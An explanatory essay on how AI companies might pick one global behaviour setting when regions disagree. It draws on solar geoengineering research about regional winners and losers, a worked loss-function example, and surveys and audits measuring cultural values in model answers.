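# Choosing one global setting for an AI system when regions want different things

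## One setting and regions that disagree

People in different countries ask an AI system the same kinds of question but often want different answers. For example, a moderator might ask a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and judge text, whether a social media post that mocks a religion should stay up. Most people may want a yes in a country where mocking a religion counts as ordinary satire, and a no in one where blasphemy is a crime. No fact about the post settles which answer is right. If one company runs one model for both countries, the model's usual answer will be wrong by the standards of at least one of them.

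The moderation case comes from Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026). *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* also mentions a hospital assistant that helps a family decide how much risk an ageing parent should take, and a designer of self-driving cars who asks a model how to weigh the people a car could harm in a crash. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions about crash dilemmas from 233 countries and territories, and people in different countries differed in how strongly they preferred to spare younger people, larger groups or people in better health. Language models' answers resemble those of Western, educated and rich populations more than those of other countries. A company that deploys one model in a hundred countries therefore applies one population's moral defaults in all of them, and the people who receive the model's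 decisions do not see those defaults and can do little to change them.

A company can sometimes avoid choosing a single setting by giving each country its own version of an AI system. When it can't, somebody has to pick one setting for everyone and deal with the regions that would have picked another. Economists and climate scientists have studied a very similar problem with a technology that would change the temperature of the whole planet.

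### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management (SRM), means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The idea dates from the 1960s and drew more attention after the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research on it in 2006. The most prominent method is stratospheric aerosol injection, which scatters fine reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather (Talati, 2025, *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*). Volcanoes already do this. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put particles into the stratosphere that slightly cooled the planet for a time. Most research so far has been computer modelling, and two of the better-known outdoor experiments were cancelled in 2024.

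One level of cooling reaches everyone because winds carry the particles around the globe. Engineers could partly control which latitudes are cooled by choosing where to inject the particles, but they could not cool India without also cooling Pakistan. The effects would still differ from place to place. Talati lists shifts in rainfall and effects on regional monsoons, with relief for some areas and new risks for others, and scientists are still unsure which areas would fall into each group. So countries may well prefer different amounts of cooling. The method is also cheap, since a small mass of particles reflects a great deal of sunlight and stays up for a year or more. Talati gives no price but judges that it could go ahead "relatively quickly and cheaply". Expense alone will therefore not stop a country that wants to act by itself (economists call such a country a free driver).

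Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between how much cooling each region would prefer and how much caution each would prefer in an AI system. Talati compares geoengineering with AI only on oversight, arguing that AI spread before any shared global framework for governing it existed and that geoengineering still has a narrow window in which to do better. Applying results about cooling to AI is therefore an inference, and it could fail wherever the two problems differ. Thermometers measure cooling, but there is no agreed way to measure how cautious a chatbot is. A company can change a model's behaviour for users in one country only. A government can also block a chatbot it dislikes, but it has no way to block cooling carried out in the stratosphere.

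### Where companies fix an AI system's settings

A setting is an adjustable feature of an AI system's behaviour, such as how readily it helps with risky research or how bluntly it talks about religion. Most such behaviour results from several stages of work rather than from a single control, and the company can change it at any stage.

A language model picks up attitudes, along with grammar and facts, from the text it is trained on. If most of that text comes from a few countries, many of the attitudes will too. The company can add or drop sources, but it is hard to predict how this will affect any single setting, and retraining from scratch on different data is the most expensive correction.

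Next, the company trains the model on human ratings. People compare answers and mark the better one. In a common version of the method, the company trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict those marks, and then adjusts the main model so that its answers score well. The product therefore reflects the raters' idea of a good answer and the instructions the company gave them. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite a finding by Ryan and colleagues (2024) that this later training also shifts a model's values in ways nobody intended.

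Some developers also write down how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A rule might allow the model to explain how vaccines work but forbid it from helping to make a virus more contagious. If the company uses the rules in training, for instance by grading answers against them, a new sentence in the document has little effect on the model until the company trains it again.

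The system prompt is much quicker to change. It is text that comes before the conversation, usually unseen by the user, and is written by the developer or a business that has built a product on the model. OpenAI said its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, so those models probably already run under a great many different prompts. It is less clear how well a prompt can change a model's moral defaults. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave models a paragraph describing a country's overall values, the answers barely changed. But telling a model to answer as a person with particular traits shifts its moral decisions more than those traits shift real people's.

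Finally, product defaults are everything the company decides around the model: which filters run, which tools are on, and who gets access. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026 and at first restricted it to a group of trusted cyber defenders (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). People outside that group could not use the model, regardless of which requests it would have fulfilled.

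The value of a setting is thus best understood as a measurement of the end result. Two companies could reach the same value in quite different ways, and a company that wants to change a setting for only one country will find some of these stages far easier to use than others.

### How many people a few companies serve

*ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News in Data, lists user figures for ChatGPT and its rivals. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users by the end of October. Meta AI, which Meta has built into WhatsApp and Instagram, reached one billion monthly users in 2025, and Meta has not given a total since. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 117 million monthly users in March 2026. Anthropic publishes no count for its model Claude, but the research firm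 Sensor Tower estimated about 245 million monthly users in May.

These numbers can't be meaningfully added together, because many people use more than one system and the companies count users differently. Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May, when Google was announcing 900 million. ChatGPT's figure may also be too high. OpenAI's method, as researchers described it in 2025, counted accounts and browser cookies, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, it is unclear whether the company still counts this way. These problems don't change the order of magnitude of the figures.

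Users are also spread widely. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) tracks messages per person across 144 countries and finds the fastest growth in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania. As that continues, more of the people affected by a default will come from countries that had little part in shaping it.

Supply is far more concentrated. In June 2026 ChatGPT handled 50 per cent of the prompts that Americans sent to seven leading assistants, and Gemini 30 per cent, according to figures from the measurement firm Comscore that Rijo cites. In January the shares had been 70 and 17 per cent, so although ChatGPT's share fell sharply, the combined share fell only from 87 to 80 per cent. Comscore did not disclose how many people it tracked or its margin of error, and the figures cover only the United States. Usage can differ greatly elsewhere, especially in mainland China, where OpenAI does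 not offer ChatGPT and people use domestic assistants. Still, about five American companies set the defaults that matter for much of the world.

### Three regions and one scale

Suppose the setting in dispute is how freely an AI system helps with research that could do good or harm. Work on how a virus enters cells can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a program that finds security flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. The setting runs from 0, where the system refuses all such requests, to 10, where it helps with all of them.

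Help with biological research is a natural candidate for a shared setting, one whose value or effects are the same for every region, because the results of research cross borders. If a permissive system in one region helps someone make a virus more contagious, a strict system in a neighboring region doesn't protect anyone from that virus. A cure would also reach other regions, though perhaps more slowly and only if they pay for it.

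In this invented example, three regions must use the same setting. A region is a country or group of countries that counts as one party to the choice. Region A has 45 per cent of the people and would choose 2, region B has 35 per cent and would choose 5, and region C has 20 per cent and would choose 9. Region A might have weak hospitals and fear an outbreak, while region C might have strong laboratories and hope for new medicines.

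Each of those preferred values is the region's ideal setting, the one it would choose if it alone decided. Giving a whole region one ideal is a simplification. In the World Values Survey, an international survey that Dao-Sy and colleagues draw on, people's values vary with age and social position within a single country. Region A's 2 would summarize the preferences of many people, some of whom want 0 and some 6.

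The example also assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each region has one best value and moving further from it in either direction is always worse. For A, 3 is worse than 2, and 4 is worse than 3. This assumption can fail. A region might like a system that refuses everything and also accept one that helps everyone, because its own laboratories could then build defences, but consider a half-open system worse than either. Such a region's preferences have two peaks, and a compromise between them would leave it worse off.

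To compare outcomes one needs a loss, a number for how badly a region fares when the setting differs from its ideal. The example uses squared distance. At a setting of 5, region A is 3 away from its ideal and its loss is 9. Squaring makes large misses count heavily, since doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Weighting each region's loss by its share of the population gives a total for any shared setting *x*:

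L(x) = 0.45(x − 2)² + 0.35(x − 5)² + 0.20(x − 9)²

| Shared setting | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (A's ideal) | 0 | 9 | 49 | 12.95 |
| 5 (B's ideal) | 9 | 0 | 16 | 7.25 |
| 9 (C's ideal) | 49 | 16 | 0 | 27.65 |

If the global setting matches one region's preference, the other two lose. The middle value, which B prefers, has the lowest total loss of the three, with a loss of 9 for A and 16 for C. A's loss still adds more to the total than C's (4.05 against 3.20) because more people live in A.

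These totals depend on assumptions that a region could reasonably reject. They treat a loss of 9 in A as equal to a loss of 9 per person in C, and a system that is 3 points too strict as just as bad as one that is 3 points too permissive. The second assumption looks doubtful for dangerous research, because a region may think an epidemic is far worse than a late medicine. Its preferences could still be single-peaked, but with a steeper slope on the permissive side, and the table would need new numbers.

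Some settings are easy to rule out because moving away from them is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 10 to 9 lowers A's loss from 64 to 49, B's from 25 to 16 and C's from 1 to 0, and moving from 1 to 2 also helps all three. Between 2 and 9 no move is a Pareto improvement, because any step down hurts C and any step up hurts A. In that range the regions need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many regions' preferences into one setting. "Do what the largest region wants" is an aggregation rule, and it gives 2. The company that built the system could also choose the setting, but it need not take the regions' preferences into account.

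A side payment is money or another benefit that a region receives for agreeing to a setting it would not otherwise choose. Suppose the setting is 2 and someone proposes 5. Region A's loss would rise by 9, so it would refuse, while B's loss would fall by 9 and C's by 33. Weighted by population, A would lose 4.05 and the others would gain 9.75 in total. If B and C can turn part of that gain into something A values enough, such as laboratories for detecting outbreaks, the move and the payment together leave all three better off.

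## What solar geoengineering studies found about winners and losers

The three-region example uses invented ideal settings. For solar geoengineering, researchers can use climate models to estimate how a given level of cooling would change temperature and rainfall in each region. To turn those changes into gains and losses, they must assume what climate each region wants. The best-known early studies found that regions would have little to disagree about, but much of that agreement came from this assumption.

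### Small disparities in the early studies

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2014), in *A multi-model assessment of regional climate disparities caused by solar geoengineering*, compared three simulations from each of 12 climate models. The first had preindustrial carbon dioxide levels, the second had four times as much carbon dioxide, and the third kept the quadrupled level but dimmed the sun enough to cancel the extra heating. The researchers divided most of the Earth's land into 22 regions. They could also estimate the effects of smaller amounts of dimming, because the models' response to dimming is nearly linear.

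Regions had little reason to disagree about temperature. Each increase in dimming brought every region in every model closer to its preindustrial temperature, up to 85 per cent of the dimming needed to return the global average to its preindustrial level. Beyond that point, at least one region became too cold, because dimming the sun evenly overcools the tropics before it cools the poles enough.

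The rainfall results were more mixed. Of the 12 models, 11 had at least one region where any amount of dimming moved rainfall further from its preindustrial level. The affected regions varied by model. Nine of the 22 regions showed this effect in at least one model, but none showed it in all 12.

Kravitz and colleagues then combined temperature and rainfall in one measure by dividing each change by the region's normal year-to-year variation, squaring the results and adding them. They raised the dimming until any further increase would have moved some region away from its old climate. With temperature and rainfall weighted equally, the dimming reached 86 to 96 per cent of the full amount, depending on the model. Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2012), who devised the method, had reached 78 per cent. By this measure, a large amount of geoengineering is a Pareto improvement on none, because every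 region ends up closer to its old climate.

Even with equal weights, the combined measure mostly reflects the result for temperature. Temperature varies much less from year to year than rainfall does, so dividing each change by its usual year-to-year variation makes the warming about ten times as large as the change in rainfall. The acceptable amount of dimming fell to zero only when nearly all the weight was on rainfall, but a region that depends on scarce rain might well choose such weights.

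Irvine (2019) estimated how much land would see climate change get worse under a smaller dose. The main model used grid cells about 25 kilometres across. Dimming the sun by 1 per cent removed about half of the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. The dimming increased the change in water availability (rain minus evaporation) on about 0.4 per cent of land outside Greenland and Antarctica, and increased the change in the year's heaviest five-day rainfall on about the same share. Across twelve other models, the share ranged more widely, up to 4.8 per cent for water availability and 7.3 per cent for heavy rain. In the main model, tropical cyclones became 17.6 per cent more powerful with doubled carbon dioxide alone and 2.4 per cent more powerful when dimming was added.

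Water availability clearly moved back towards its present level on only 26 per cent of the land, and heavy rainfall did so on 42 per cent. Elsewhere the difference was too small to tell from chance, so the other 99.6 per cent of the land cannot all be counted as gaining. The temperature result was much stronger, with less warming on all of the land.

Both papers treat a smaller change in climate as a better outcome. Kravitz and colleagues measure the change from each region's preindustrial climate, and Irvine measures it from each place's present climate. Kravitz and colleagues acknowledge that Arctic shipping and high-latitude farming may do better in a warmer climate, and Irvine acknowledges that some communities may prefer the altered climate. But the calculations don't account for such preferences. A cold country that prefers to be 2 °C warmer would count as a winner if geoengineering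 removed that warming.

### The residual climate response model

Moreno-Cruz and colleagues introduced the residual climate response model in 2012. *Diverging Regional Climate Preferences and the Assessment of Solar Geoengineering* (Pfrommer, 2018) gives the model's mathematics for temperature alone, which is simple enough to work by hand.

Let *wᵢ* be the warming that carbon dioxide causes in region *i*, and *cᵢ* the cooling that one unit of geoengineering causes there. One unit is the amount that returns the global average temperature to its old value. At a level of *x* units, the region's residual temperature, the change that geoengineering leaves in place, is

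rᵢ(x) = wᵢ − x·cᵢ

Each region's damage is the square of its residual temperature, and total damage is the sum over all regions:

D(x) = Σ (wᵢ − x·cᵢ)²

This is the same kind of loss as in the three-region example, except that every region has equal weight and that one unit of the setting may have a larger effect in some regions than in others. The best level is the one where a small change in *x* no longer lowers the total. Setting the slope of D to zero gives

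x* = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

The share of the damage that remains at the best level depends only on how closely the pattern of cooling matches the pattern of warming. With two regions, the changes can be plotted on a graph with one region on each axis. Warming is an arrow from the origin, and the cooling from geoengineering is another. Changing the level of geoengineering changes the length of the cooling arrow but not its direction. If the two arrows lie on the same line, some level cancels the warming in both regions, and if they are at right angles, no level reduces the damage. For an angle φ between them, the share of the damage that remains at the best level is sin²φ.

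Using 13 climate models and the same 22 regions as Kravitz and colleagues, Pfrommer found an angle of only 2.9 degrees, so the best level removes 99.7 per cent of the damage. The regions' ideal levels are also close together, ranging from 0.93 units in Southeast Asia to 1.12 in northern Asia. This is like three regions having ideal settings of 4.7, 5 and 5.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, and they would hardly need an aggregation rule.

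The range is narrow because *wᵢ* is measured from a past climate. If every region wants its old temperature back, regions can disagree only to the extent that the cooling is uneven, and it is fairly even. Heyen and colleagues (2015) criticized this premise as the "change-is-bad" assumption. Pfrommer lists evidence against it, such as studies in which crop yields, hours of work and economic output rise with temperature up to a point and then fall. If those studies are right, a cold country has some reason to welcome warming, and a hot one may want a climate cooler than it has ever had.

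Kravitz and Sikka (2021), in *Conducting more inclusive solar geoengineering research*, point out that the measure in Kravitz's 2014 paper scores a region that is 1 °C too cold the same as one that is 1 °C too warm, and that squaring the changes makes the choice of baseline matter more. Averaging over 22 large regions also hides differences within them. Different places in South Asia, for example, would need different amounts of dimming to restore their old temperature or rainfall. Kravitz and Sikka also found that later authors had cited the 2014 paper for conflicting claims: that moderate geoengineering benefits everyone, that it creates winners and losers, and a mixture of the two.

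### When one region likes some warming

Heyen and colleagues showed how much the assumption can matter with an example that Pfrommer later built on. It has a warm region, which averages 15 °C, and a cool region, which averages 8 °C. Carbon dioxide will heat the warm region by 2.5 °C and the cool region by 3 °C. Geoengineering cools both by the same number of degrees, so no amount of it can return both to their old temperatures.

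In the first case, both regions want the old climate. Without geoengineering, total damage is 2.5² + 3² = 15.25. The best compromise is 2.75 °C of cooling, halfway between the two regions' needs. The warm region is then 0.25 °C too cold and the cool region 0.25 °C too warm, so total damage falls to 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, or 0.8 per cent of the original.

Another rule is to stop earlier, at the point where more cooling would harm one of the regions. The warm region reaches its ideal temperature at 2.5 °C of cooling. The cool region still has 0.5 °C of unwanted warming, so the total damage is 0.5² = 0.25, or 1.6 per cent of the original. Either rule removes almost all the damage, which leaves the regions little to disagree about.

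Now suppose the cool region would like to be 2 °C warmer than it used to be, perhaps because its harvests would improve. It still wants some geoengineering, since 3 °C of warming is 1 °C more than it likes. Without any cooling, damage is 2.5² + 1² = 7.25. The best compromise drops to 1.75 °C of cooling, which leaves the cool region 0.75 °C colder than it wants and the other region 0.75 °C warmer. Damage is then 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, or 15.5 per cent of the damage without cooling (Heyen and colleagues give 15 per cent).

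The cool region now reaches its ideal first, after 1 °C of cooling. If geoengineering stops there, the warm region still has 1.5 °C of unwanted warming, and the total damage is 1.5² = 2.25, or 31 per cent of the damage without geoengineering.

| | Both want the old climate | Cool region wants 2 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Damage without cooling | 15.25 | 7.25 |
| Cooling at the best compromise | 2.75 °C | 1.75 °C |
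| Damage left at the best compromise | 0.125 (0.8%) | 1.125 (15.5%) |
| Cooling before it hurts one region | 2.5 °C | 1 °C |
| Damage left at that point | 0.25 (1.6%) | 2.25 (31%) |

The percentages exaggerate the contrast because the damage without cooling is also smaller in the right-hand column. A cool region that wants most of the warming is harmed less by it. The damage left at the best compromise is nine times as large in absolute terms, compared with nineteen times in percentage terms. The angle between what the regions need and what geoengineering can deliver grows from about 5 degrees to about 23.

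The climate physics is the same in both columns, but changing what one region wants turned an almost perfect compromise into a mediocre one. Heyen and colleagues chose the 2 °C by hand, so the example doesn't show how far real countries differ.

### Differences that a new level can absorb

Pfrommer then worked out which differences in preference cause trouble. Let *dᵢ* be the warming that region *i* would like to keep. The residual temperature becomes *wᵢ* − *dᵢ* − *x*·*cᵢ*, and any list of wishes can be split into two parts:

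dᵢ = s·cᵢ + eᵢ, where s = Σ dᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

The *s*·*cᵢ* part has the same pattern across regions as the cooling. If all regions wanted to keep some warming in this pattern, turning geoengineering down by *s* units would leave them with it. The best level becomes *x*\* − *s*, and every region is exactly as far from its ideal as before.

The *eᵢ* part, by contrast, doesn't change the best level, and no level can offset it. Each region's residual temperature therefore changes by the full amount of its *eᵢ*.

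In the two-region example, the warm region wants no extra warming and the cool region wants 2 °C. These wishes can be split into a shared wish for 1 °C of warming and a difference from it, with the warm region wanting 1 °C less and the cool region 1 °C more. The shared wish lowers the best level of cooling from 2.75 to 1.75 °C and hurts neither region. The differences take the warm region from 0.25 °C too cold to 0.75 °C too warm, and the cool region from 0.25 °C too warm to 0.75 °C too cold.

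A small difference in what the regions want can make compromise easier. If the cool region wanted 0.5 °C of warming, both regions would need 2.5 °C of cooling, so they would agree. If it wanted up to 1 °C, the best compromise would be at least as good as when both regions wanted the old climate.

Pfrommer found the same pattern with the 13 climate models. In one version of the test, four regions in the far north want a warmer climate than before and nine regions near the equator want a cooler one, by the same number of degrees. In the other version, four regions further south, including Tibet and parts of North America, also want a warmer climate. If carbon dioxide warms regions by 4 °C on average, the compromise works better when these regions want a 0.2 °C change than when every region wants the old climate. This is because evenly spread dimming leaves the north slightly warmer than before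 and the tropics slightly cooler, which is what those regions now want. The advantage disappears when the desired change reaches 0.5 °C in the first version or 0.4 °C in the second.

After that, disagreement grows quickly. With wishes of 2 °C, the best level still removes 92 per cent of total damage in the first version and 86 per cent in the second. At 4 °C, where northern regions would like all of the average warming, it removes 73 and 57 per cent. Even then, the best level hardly moves from the 1.03 units it was when everyone wanted the old climate, becoming 1.16 in one version and 0.96 in the other. Northern and tropical wishes nearly cancel out in the average, so someone who looked only at the best level would conclude that preferences made little difference.

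None of these researchers discuss AI, so applying the split to an AI system is an inference, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that after an accident regions A, B and C each become one point more cautious about risky research. The setting with the lowest total loss falls by one point, and no region's loss changes. Suppose instead that A's ideal falls from 2 to 1.6 while C's rises from 9 to 9.9. The setting with the lowest total loss stays the same, but that total rises from about 6.9 to 9.7. A company that tracks only its users' average preference would notice the first change but miss the second.

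Pfrommer's results weaken the critique somewhat. The early finding holds if countries' preferred temperatures differ from their past climates by a few tenths of a degree, but not if they differ by several degrees, so someone has to estimate what countries want.

### Estimating each country's preference

In *Turning the Global Thermostat*, Rickels, Quaas and colleagues (2018) tried to infer each country's preferred climate from economic data. They assumed that a country prefers the climate in which its economy produces most.

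The researchers first used a climate model to estimate how geoengineering would change temperature and rainfall in 20,577 cells, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Geoengineering cooled every cell. It reduced rainfall in 14,646 cells and increased it in the rest.

Next, they compared economic output across about 16,000 cells with different climates, allowing for differences between countries and for things like elevation and distance from the coast. Output rose with average temperature up to 14.35 °C and then fell. Rainfall also had a best value. Leaving rainfall out, a country's gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what it produces in a year) follows

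ln GDPᵢ = zᵢ − k(Tᵢ − T\*)²

*Tᵢ* is the country's temperature, *T*\* is the best temperature, *k* measures how sensitive output is to temperature, and *zᵢ* stands for everything else. Replacing *T*\* with the country's own past temperature gives the problem that Moreno-Cruz and colleagues solved in 2012. The two groups of studies disagree largely because they use different temperatures for *T*\*.

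Rickels and colleagues projected each country's GDP under high emissions, using growth rates that already include harm from warming. For each future year, they looked for the "efficient" level of geoengineering, the level that would maximize world GDP after costs. They put the cost at 45 billion dollars a year for each watt per square metre of sunlight reflected with existing aircraft, which new aircraft designed for the job might reduce to 5 billion. Which figure they used made very little difference to the efficient level.

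They then asked whether each country would want a little more cooling if there were none, and if the efficient level were already in place.

| Position of the country | Countries, 2050 | Countries, 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay for more cooling by itself in both cases | 9 | 9 |
| Would pay for more only once the efficient level is in place | 1 | 1 |
| Would pay for the first cooling by itself, but not for more than the efficient level | 0 | 3 |
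| Wants more in both cases, but would not pay for it alone | 116 | 117 |
| Gains overall, but finds the efficient level too high | 4 | 1 |
| Wants a little cooling, but loses overall at the efficient level | 2 | 6 |
| Loses from any cooling | 47 | 42 |

The bottom row holds about a quarter of all countries here, including Canada and Russia, whereas it is empty for temperature when every region wants its past climate back. India and Brazil are in the top row. The United States finds the efficient level too high in 2050, but by 2060 it has warmed enough to be roughly content. Rickels and colleagues expect such changes in countries already close to the best temperature, so an agreement that suits them in one decade may not suit them in the next.

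In 2050, 126 of the 179 countries would prefer more cooling than the efficient level and 53 would prefer less. The efficient level is lower than most countries would like because the calculation measures losses in dollars rather than counting countries or people equally, so a 1 per cent loss in a rich economy can outweigh a 10 per cent loss in a poor one. Leaving out the United States would raise the efficient level for 2050 by about 1.4 watts per square metre.

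With dollar weights, the efficient level of geoengineering is highest if it starts in 2050, then declines, and is zero from 2080, even though the planet keeps warming and more countries suffer from it. This happens because warming has by then slowed growth in hot countries so much that their wishes count for less. A rule that maximizes total output can thus give less weight to regions' wishes because those regions have already been harmed. The same could happen with an AI system if a company weighted regions by revenue, although nobody has tested this.

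With geoengineering at the efficient level in 2050, Canada's GDP would be about 30 per cent lower than without it, and India's about 15 per cent higher. Canada's loss is measured against a warmer world in which it would have gained a great deal, not against its GDP today.

Rickels and colleagues find changes of this size implausible and ask readers to treat the results as qualitative. One reason is that they compare different places at a single point in time. Cool places may be richer for historical reasons that have little to do with temperature, in which case cooling a hot country would not make it rich. Their model also leaves out trade, so Canada and Russia go on gaining from warming even when few "serious trading partners" would be left. It omits storms, sea-level rise, migration and conflict too, and voters may care about things that GDP does not measure, such as losing blue skies.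 Rickels and colleagues think that countries' true ideal levels may be closer together than the estimates suggest, partly because no trading nation can ignore what happens to the others.

The order of countries seems more reliable than the figures themselves. Only a large error would put Canada among the countries that want strong cooling, or India among those that want none. A smaller error could misclassify a country near the best temperature or distort any side payment calculated from these figures.

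### Growth forecasts and newer evidence

The published version, Rickels, Quaas and colleagues (2020), *Who turns the global thermostat and by how much?*, examines 2050 under several forecasts of population and economic growth. It measures output by gross value added, which is close to GDP. In these forecasts, countries that are now poor and hot will produce a larger share of world output than they do today, so their wish for cooling counts for more. How much more depends on the forecast, so the efficient level of cooling varies considerably even when the climate is the same. That level depends more on differences in growth between regions than on how differently climate change affects them. Rainfall also limits it, because enough cooling to bring temperature to its best value would change rainfall too much.

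In the 2018 version, switching to growth rates that left out the harm from warming raised the efficient level of solar geoengineering late in the century from zero to more than enough to offset all the warming from greenhouse gases. Two people could therefore agree on the physics, every country's ideal climate and the aggregation rule, and still recommend opposite policies because they expect India to grow at different rates.

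Recent work casts some doubt on how long the harm to growth lasts. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) used data on regions within nearly all countries and found that unusual weather had a large effect on growth in the short run but no statistically significant effect in the long run, except in the coldest and hottest places. If that is right, the forecasts in the 2018 version probably exaggerate how far many moderately warm countries fall behind. The exceptions still matter because the coldest and hottest places are also the ones whose wishes are furthest apart. Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2025), several of whom also wrote the thermostat papers, have since derived a new equation for the effects of temperature and rainfall on output. It accounts for poorer economies' tendency to catch up with richer ones, which could otherwise be mistaken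 for an effect of climate.

Early studies mostly tested whether a region would be better off with geoengineering than with unchecked warming. A newer modelling study, *Not All 1.5°C Worlds Are Equal* (Hwong, Shmuel and colleagues, 2026), instead compared two worlds where warming is held to 1.5 °C above preindustrial levels, one by cutting emissions and the other by using aircraft to put reflective particles in the stratosphere. It focused most on South Asia, East Asia, East Africa and the south and centre of the Americas.

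The two worlds had the same average temperature but different regional climates. Reflective particles produced substantial imbalances between regions and seasons, especially in rainfall and other parts of the water cycle, and made extreme heat at night worse in several regions. These results are consistent with those of Kravitz and colleagues and Irvine, because a region can be better off with geoengineering than under unchecked warming and still worse off than if everyone had cut emissions. Its government could want the same climate throughout, yet support geoengineering when the only alternative is a hotter planet and oppose it when emission cuts are still possible.

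## Measuring what each region wants from an AI system

Rickels and colleagues could estimate a country's preferred climate from its economic output. No similar statistic shows how cautious a country would like a chatbot to be, so researchers have to ask people. They have put moral dilemmas to the public, surveyed people's values and had them rate models' answers, and AI companies have started running their own consultations. This work shows a good deal about what people like and dislike, but researchers would still have to estimate a number like region A's 2 from answers to some other question.

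### Moral dilemmas and value surveys

The Moral Machine, an online game in ten languages, collected players' decisions about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, players chose between sparing law-abiding bystanders and sparing pedestrians who might be jaywalking, and most spared the bystanders. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) sorted countries into three large clusters by their players' choices and found that the differences correlated with countries' institutions and culture.

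Players of the game chose what a machine should do, which is close to choosing an ideal setting. But anyone could play, so a country's players may not resemble its population. Only 130 countries had 100 or more responses, according to MIT News, and even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A person's choice between two groups of pedestrians also reveals little about how they would want a chatbot to answer a medical question.

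The World Values Survey has much better samples. It has run since 1981 and covered 120 countries in seven waves, according to King's College London's *Trust in trouble?* (2023). In the latest wave, interviewers in most countries met randomly chosen people face to face. They asked people, for example, how important religion was in their lives and whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents.

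Such answers describe what people value in their own lives, so someone has to guess what they imply for an AI system. A devout person might want an assistant that shares her faith, or one that leaves religion to her and her family.

### The April 2026 audit

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used this survey to judge advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each system received ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts covered ten countries. Some prompts were in the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India".

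Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's own values, taken from the World Values Survey.

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey score, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the systems learned an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. The average gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was widest on whether a woman should give up her career after marriage. The advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey scores.

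The survey scores are the weak part of this comparison. The audit identifies survey questions by number, and most of the numbers don't match the stated topics in the World Values Survey questionnaire:

| Question | Topic in the audit | Topic in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
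| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

If the audit used the questions it lists, it compared the advice on eight of the ten dilemmas with answers about something else.

Some of the scores are also suspiciously extreme. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on four dilemmas, so its gap on them cannot be positive. Nigeria scores between 1.00 and 1.09 on four, so its gap on those is almost certain to be positive. Jeripity Venkata explains the exact values as averages at the end of a question's answer scale, but a national average can reach the end of the scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. It seems more likely that the calculation stretched the scale so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. In that case, a 5 means "highest of the countries compared", and subtracting it from a score for advice makes little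 sense.

Across the ten dilemmas, the survey scores average 2.05 for Nigeria and 4.11 for Japan. Adding the gaps back to these scores gives an average advice score of about 3.9 for Nigerian users and 3.7 for Japanese users. So the systems gave both groups almost equally individualist advice, and the gaps have opposite signs mainly because the survey scores are two points apart. Japan may be an exception only because of how the audit built its scale.

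The audit is better evidence about the systems than about the countries. Jeripity Venkata notes that it measures how models behave, not what users in these countries want. One of the scoring models rated the answers about 4.6 out of 5 for encouraging personal autonomy, and its scores were high on every dilemma. The scoring models may themselves favor autonomy, and they agreed with each other only moderately (correlation 0.575).

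### Ratings of models' answers

A more direct method is to show people several answers and ask which they prefer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, did this in late 2023 with 1,500 people who do paid tasks online. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose most of the topics, and many were about values or controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

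The ranking of the models depended on where participants came from. One model ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among people in Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, because rankings also changed a lot between random samples of 100 people.

The 1,396 PRISM participants whose ratings *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reanalyses were living in 35 countries. The figure of 75 countries often given for PRISM counts countries of birth. All the participants spoke English, and many came from the United States and Britain. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset of values from several countries, criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

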